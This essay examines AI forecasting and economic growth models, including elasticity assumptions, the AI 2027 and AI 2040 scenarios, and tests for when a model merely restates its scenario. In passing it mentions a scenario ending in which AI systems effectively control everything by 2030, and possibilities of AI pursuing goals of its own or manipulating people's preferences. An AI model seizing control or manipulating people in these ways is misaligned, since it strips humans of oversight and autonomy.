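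Among the compute-based forecasts, those that expected fast growth in chips and time horizons have so far matched events better than Davidson's original date of 2040. The evidence is weaker for the older forecasts based on the human brain, although the AI Futures Project considers their record surprisingly good. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrongly predicted human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, predicted it for the late 2020s, so their forecasts can't be judged yet.

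Economic growth data can't yet distinguish between the growth models. Korinek and colleagues' estimates of AI use and gains in mid-2026 imply that AI had raised total productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent. That is less than the usual revisions to a single year's GDP, so Acemoglu's small effect and the start of an explosive path would look the same in the data. The extreme scenario should be visible by 2028, since it adds an average of 8 percentage points to annual growth between mid-2026 and 2030. It may take until the end of the decade to tell the modest and substantial scenarios apart. Evidence on the elasticity between tasks will take longer, because the elasticity matters most once AI does a large share of the work.

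## When does a model only restate the scenario?

Until there are better data on the elasticity between tasks, modellers have to choose a value, and someone who favours a particular scenario can choose the value that produces it. The model then only restates the scenario and gives it no support, because the result follows directly from an assumption taken from the scenario.

All models derive their results from their assumptions, but a model merely restates a scenario when its most influential assumption has no support outside that scenario. Suppose robot factories double every year in a scenario. A modeller enters that doubling time and finds that robots outnumber people by 2035. The calculation may be correct, but the date is no better supported than the doubling time.

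### Choosing the elasticity to fit the story

Suppose half of all tasks become free and workers move to the others. The formula for unautomated tasks then limits output to 2^(1/(1 − σ)) times its old level, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Elasticity | Largest rise in output | Who uses the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 2.3 times | Low end of the range in Epoch AI's GATE |
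| 0.50 | 4 times | Korinek and colleagues |
| 0.61 | 5.9 times | GATE's default |
| 0.70 | 10 times | Illustration |
| 0.83 | 59 times | High end of GATE's range |
| 0.85 | 100 times | Illustration |

A modeller can also start from the boom and solve for the elasticity, σ. For output to rise M-fold, σ must be 1 − ln 2/ln M. A decade of 30 percent growth requires 0.74, and the 200-fold rise in *AI 2040* requires 0.87. Some elasticity will fit any boom larger than a doubling, and the finished model looks the same whether the modeller started from the elasticity or from the boom.

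The model can test the scenario once the elasticity is set from outside evidence. If the elasticity is 0.5, automating half of all tasks can't produce 30 percent annual growth for a decade. AI would have to take over 73 percent of tasks, or 93 percent for the 200-fold rise, so the scenario's writer would have to defend a much larger claim about automation.

There is little outside evidence for the elasticity, though. Tadepalli notes that modellers usually set it between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour across the whole economy. He finds no estimate for how easily AI and human researchers replace each other in research tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a recent estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, which would limit the rise in output to a factor of between 3.2 and 4. But they also show that this differs from the elasticity between tasks, because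 firms give more tasks to machines when wages rise.

*Comment on Barnett (2025)* examines Matthew Barnett's attempt, in a piece for Epoch AI, to measure directly how easily remote work replaces on-site work. Barnett asked what would happen if AI made the remote workforce 1,000 times larger, and he estimated this elasticity from the shift to home working during the COVID-19 pandemic. With his optimistic value of 10, output rises 300-fold, and with his pessimistic value of 0.5, it rises 1.5- to 3-fold. The comment objects that the tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, and that government stimulus supported output at the same time. Both would make remote work look like a better substitute than it is. The pessimistic value is also weakly supported, because it comes from a rough guess about how shoppers in developing countries respond to food prices.

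Even a perfect measurement of today's elasticity might not apply to such a large change. The comment describes an economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm. Customers switch easily between the two firms' products, but neither firm can replace on-site work with remote work. When remote work first becomes cheaper, customers buy more accounting, and the whole economy behaves as if its elasticity were about 10. After they have switched, the on-site work that accounting still needs becomes the bottleneck. In one version of this economy, output levels off at about 2.3 times its original amount.

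### Five tests for restatement

The quickest way to tell whether a model only restates a claim is to check whether the claim is an input. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, people use AI in 30 percent of work by 2030. The modellers entered that figure themselves, so the model's output is no evidence for it. In the same run, office wages fall 11.5 percent below their path without AI. The model derives this fall from separate assumptions about job search and wage adjustment, so someone who accepts the 30 percent but doubts the fall has a result to consider. Whether a model is circular therefore depends on which claim it is used to support.

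A more laborious test is to change the input and see whether the result still holds. Tadepalli tested his model of self-accelerating AI research this way, drawing six inputs at random 200,000 times and measuring how much of the uncertainty about an explosion each one caused. Learning the growth rate of AI efficiency would remove 45 percent of that uncertainty, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. A result that changes this much can't support a scenario whose writer simply assumes fast efficiency growth. His finding that efficiency is usually the tighter constraint is more robust, since it holds in most draws.

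The elasticity between research tasks accounts for only 2 percent of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. Even if it were zero, the central estimate for the spread of automation would be 1.35, still above the required 1. This parameter can turn a fourfold boom into a hundredfold one in a growth model, but it barely matters here, which is hard to guess without varying it. Random draws change only the parameter values, though. In all 200,000 draws, people keep some research tasks forever and experiments never run short of chips, because those assumptions are part of the equations.

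It also matters whether the modellers set their parameters from outside evidence, or at least without seeing the result. The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027* needed a value for the returns to research effort. The AI Futures Project explains that the team derived this value from its own estimate of how long people would need to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. With that value, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The acceleration therefore came largely from extending the team's estimate of one step to the later ones.

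For their next model, the team used indirect data on other skills to estimate how fast AI's research judgement would improve. They attribute most of the difference between the two models to this parameter. Replacing a guess with even indirect data therefore changed the median case from an accelerating process to a slowing one. Setting a parameter blind, as Lifland did for the time-horizon trend, is a weaker safeguard because it adds no information about the world.

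Another test is whether the result could have changed the story. The timelines model for *AI 2027* largely fails this test, because the team half-expected the answer and was reluctant to move the date. An informal exercise without equations had more influence. Lifland says on AXRP that the team tried for a while to write a good ending in which people needed more than two or three months to make AI safe. They couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic, so they dropped that plot, and the published ending relies on a short slowdown that happens to be enough. Modellers could make their checks equally serious by writing down in advance which result would make them change the story, such as a median date after 2030.

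Another test is whether the model produced anything its makers didn't expect. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model did. With Lifland's median settings, it moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before that point, and one from counting the chips that experiments need. Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another year, and revised parameters added the last. The model clashed with Kokotajlo's intuition that automated coding couldn't be more than five years away. He decided his intuition was probably wrong and mostly followed the model.

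This shows that the model's result was more than a restatement of his opinion, but not that the model was right. Less than a year later, the team moved its forecasts back towards his original intuition because of METR's evidence from Anthropic. A surprising result can also come from a programming error, so surprise is the weakest of these tests.

### Modest forecasts can be restatements too

Acemoglu's formula assumes that firms profitably use AI in 4.6 percent of tasks over ten years. If AI did all of that work for nothing, the cost saving would be 100 percent, and productivity would still rise by only

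0.20 × 0.23 × 1 × 0.535 = 2.5 percent

over the decade. However good AI becomes at those tasks, the formula can't give a larger gain, because the share of tasks is fixed in advance. The small result is built in just as firmly as the early date was in *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve. Anyone who cites the formula against a scenario in which AI spreads to most tasks is answering one assumption with another.

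Acemoglu's inputs have better outside support than the rate of acceleration in *AI 2027*. But they describe the AI of the early 2020s, and keeping the share of tasks constant for ten years assumes that AI won't become useful for much more work, which is the claim in dispute. The formula works well for estimating what existing tools are worth.

Calibrating a model to history can have a similar effect. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that AI may change some of the parameters Jones and Tonetti treat as permanent. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work, or choose better research directions, the exponents in the idea production function would change. Their model also spreads innovation over all tasks, whereas companies have strong incentives to direct research at the bottlenecks. Using historical values assumes that these things stay roughly as they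 were.

Jones and Tonetti deal with this better than most modellers. They label one calibration as a continuation of historical patterns and the other as a break with the past, so readers can see which assumption produces which future. Their data can't show which calibration will apply. The objection also doesn't include an alternative forecast, and it comes with an admission that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

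### What economists leave unstated

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* argues more broadly that economic models of artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually rest on an unstated assumption that today's institutions and human control will remain in place. Economists reduce the world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations, and the hard part is choosing what to leave out. The mathematics is usually right, but an economist with different intuitions could have found other mathematics and reached a different conclusion.

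Some of these assumptions are so familiar that economists rarely list them. They model people as the only consumers, although AI systems might own capital and spend money on goals of their own. They treat people's preferences as fairly stable, although AI might influence adults as easily as parents influence a five-year-old. They assume secure property rights, which depend on a state able and willing to enforce them. They separate capital from labour, although AI can be copied like a machine and learn like a worker. Economists sometimes notice that they have overlooked such assumptions. Cunningham writes in *Taking AGI Literally* (2026) that after two years of working on the economics of AI, he had never really asked what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can.

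The essay's most concrete example is comparative advantage, the principle that people can find work even alongside someone who is better at everything, because that person's time is limited. An AI's time is not limited like this if anyone can start another copy. If a copy does an hour of office work for one cent, no employer will pay a person much more than a cent for that hour. The principle still holds, but the wage is too low to live on. The example assumes cheap computing power, so it applies better to a mature AI economy than to the first years of a chip shortage.

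The essay recommends either accounting for every important consideration, including politics and military power, or building a narrow model and stating clearly where it applies. It objects to presenting narrow models as broad ones. If an analysis ignores ten considerations that could each reverse its result, and the usual view of each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the analysis has only a 0.6 percent chance of holding.

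That calculation assumes the ten considerations are independent and all bear on the same conclusion. If only three do, the chance is 22 percent. In the replies to *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, one reader similarly asks which conclusions fail. The reader agrees that economists can easily write a rigorous but misguided model, but doesn't see how AI consumers or changeable preferences would undermine forecasts of explosive growth or a falling labour share.

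The essay's writer names Acemoglu's paper and an essay by Philip Trammell, and puts the chance that their central assumptions hold at around one in a thousand for the first and one in a hundred for the second. The writer doesn't derive these numbers, so they are no better supported than the assumptions the writer is criticising. The writer also names Korinek as an economist who avoids the mistake. Another economist agrees with the essay and blames academic publishing, because reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors prefer small changes to established ones. A further reply adds that most models assume strong competition, though AI may concentrate market power.

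The reader's objection is right about total output, because machines that build machines can grow at the same rate whoever owns them. It is much less convincing about who benefits. In a later exchange, the essay's writer imagines a philanthropist who sets up a foundation run by AI and tells it to advance science and reinvest all its income. The AI does what its founder asked and output rises, but none of the income reaches people. A forecast of household income has to assume that arrangements like this remain rare.

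The unstated assumptions in models of AI scenarios often include the claim in dispute. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, AI systems effectively control everything by 2030. A model that assumes secure human property rights can't be evidence against that ending, because the assumption already rules it out. The dividend in *AI 2040* likewise depends on governments still being able to collect permit fees from the owners of billions of robots. A growth model can show whether there is enough output to pay the dividend, but not whether governments could collect the fees.

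### Is a weak model better than none?

The AI Futures Project says that nobody should completely trust its model, which relies on many guesses. It publishes the model anyway, because its forecasters would otherwise weigh the same considerations in their heads, where nobody could inspect them. It also finds that models help show which arguments matter most. Its best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

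The history of the *AI 2027* timelines model supports this defence. The team hadn't realised that the model left out diminishing returns to research, and they have since fixed this. In a purely verbal forecast, the same mistake could easily have gone unnoticed. Corrections are also easier to follow when the model is public. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lets readers switch between methods of forecasting automated coding, and each forecaster gives weights to them.

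Models can also show where people disagree. We can use the inputs in the MIT Stone Center's calculator to break down the tenfold gap between Acemoglu's estimate and Aghion and Bunel's. On a logarithmic scale, 47 percent of the gap comes from the share of tasks exposed to AI, 33 percent from the share worth automating, 17 percent from the cost savings, and the small remainder from labour's share. Better measurement of exposure would therefore do the most to settle the dispute. Similarly, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* reports that Jones and Tonetti's paper cleared up what was puzzling in a talk by Jones. The critic could then trace much of the gap between 13 percent growth in 2040 and at least 30 percent to how early automation happens.

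There is also a practical case for using weak forecasts, since people have to make decisions before good models exist. Someone who ignores a weak forecast and carries on as usual is still relying on a forecast, normally an unstated one that little will change. In AI policy, the best preparation for AGI in three years may differ greatly from the best preparation for AGI in thirty, and a compromise may serve neither case well, so even rough evidence about dates can be valuable.

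A flawed model may be good enough to justify cheap precautions but not expensive ones. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent $10 million of harm if superhuman coders arrive by the end of 2027. It is worth taking if the chance of their arriving by then is above 10 percent. Correcting the *AI 2027* model lowered its estimate of that chance from about 55 to about 30 percent, so the precaution is worth taking either way. If the precaution cost $4 million, the threshold would be 40 percent, and the correction would reverse the decision.

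This defence of weak evidence doesn't cover a restatement, which provides no evidence. Someone who thinks a story is 10 percent likely, then raises that to 50 percent after seeing equations that contain the story's own assumptions, has counted those assumptions twice. This mistake becomes more likely as results spread. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* describes how a paper can state its assumptions carefully while blog posts and short references repeat the conclusion without them.

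Lifland has conceded that the forecasters didn't prominently disclose how much the *AI 2027* timelines forecast depended on parameters they had chosen. He hesitated to add a disclaimer because he feared that readers outside the field would dismiss a forecast he considered informative. His worry is understandable, but readers can't give a forecast the right weight unless they know how much of it is judgement. Publishing weak models is worthwhile if modellers say which inputs came from the scenario and show the result without the most disputed input. The *AI 2027* forecasters could have done much of this in one sentence by stating that, with median settings, the superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 if the time-horizon trend accelerates by itself and in September 2028 if it doesn't.
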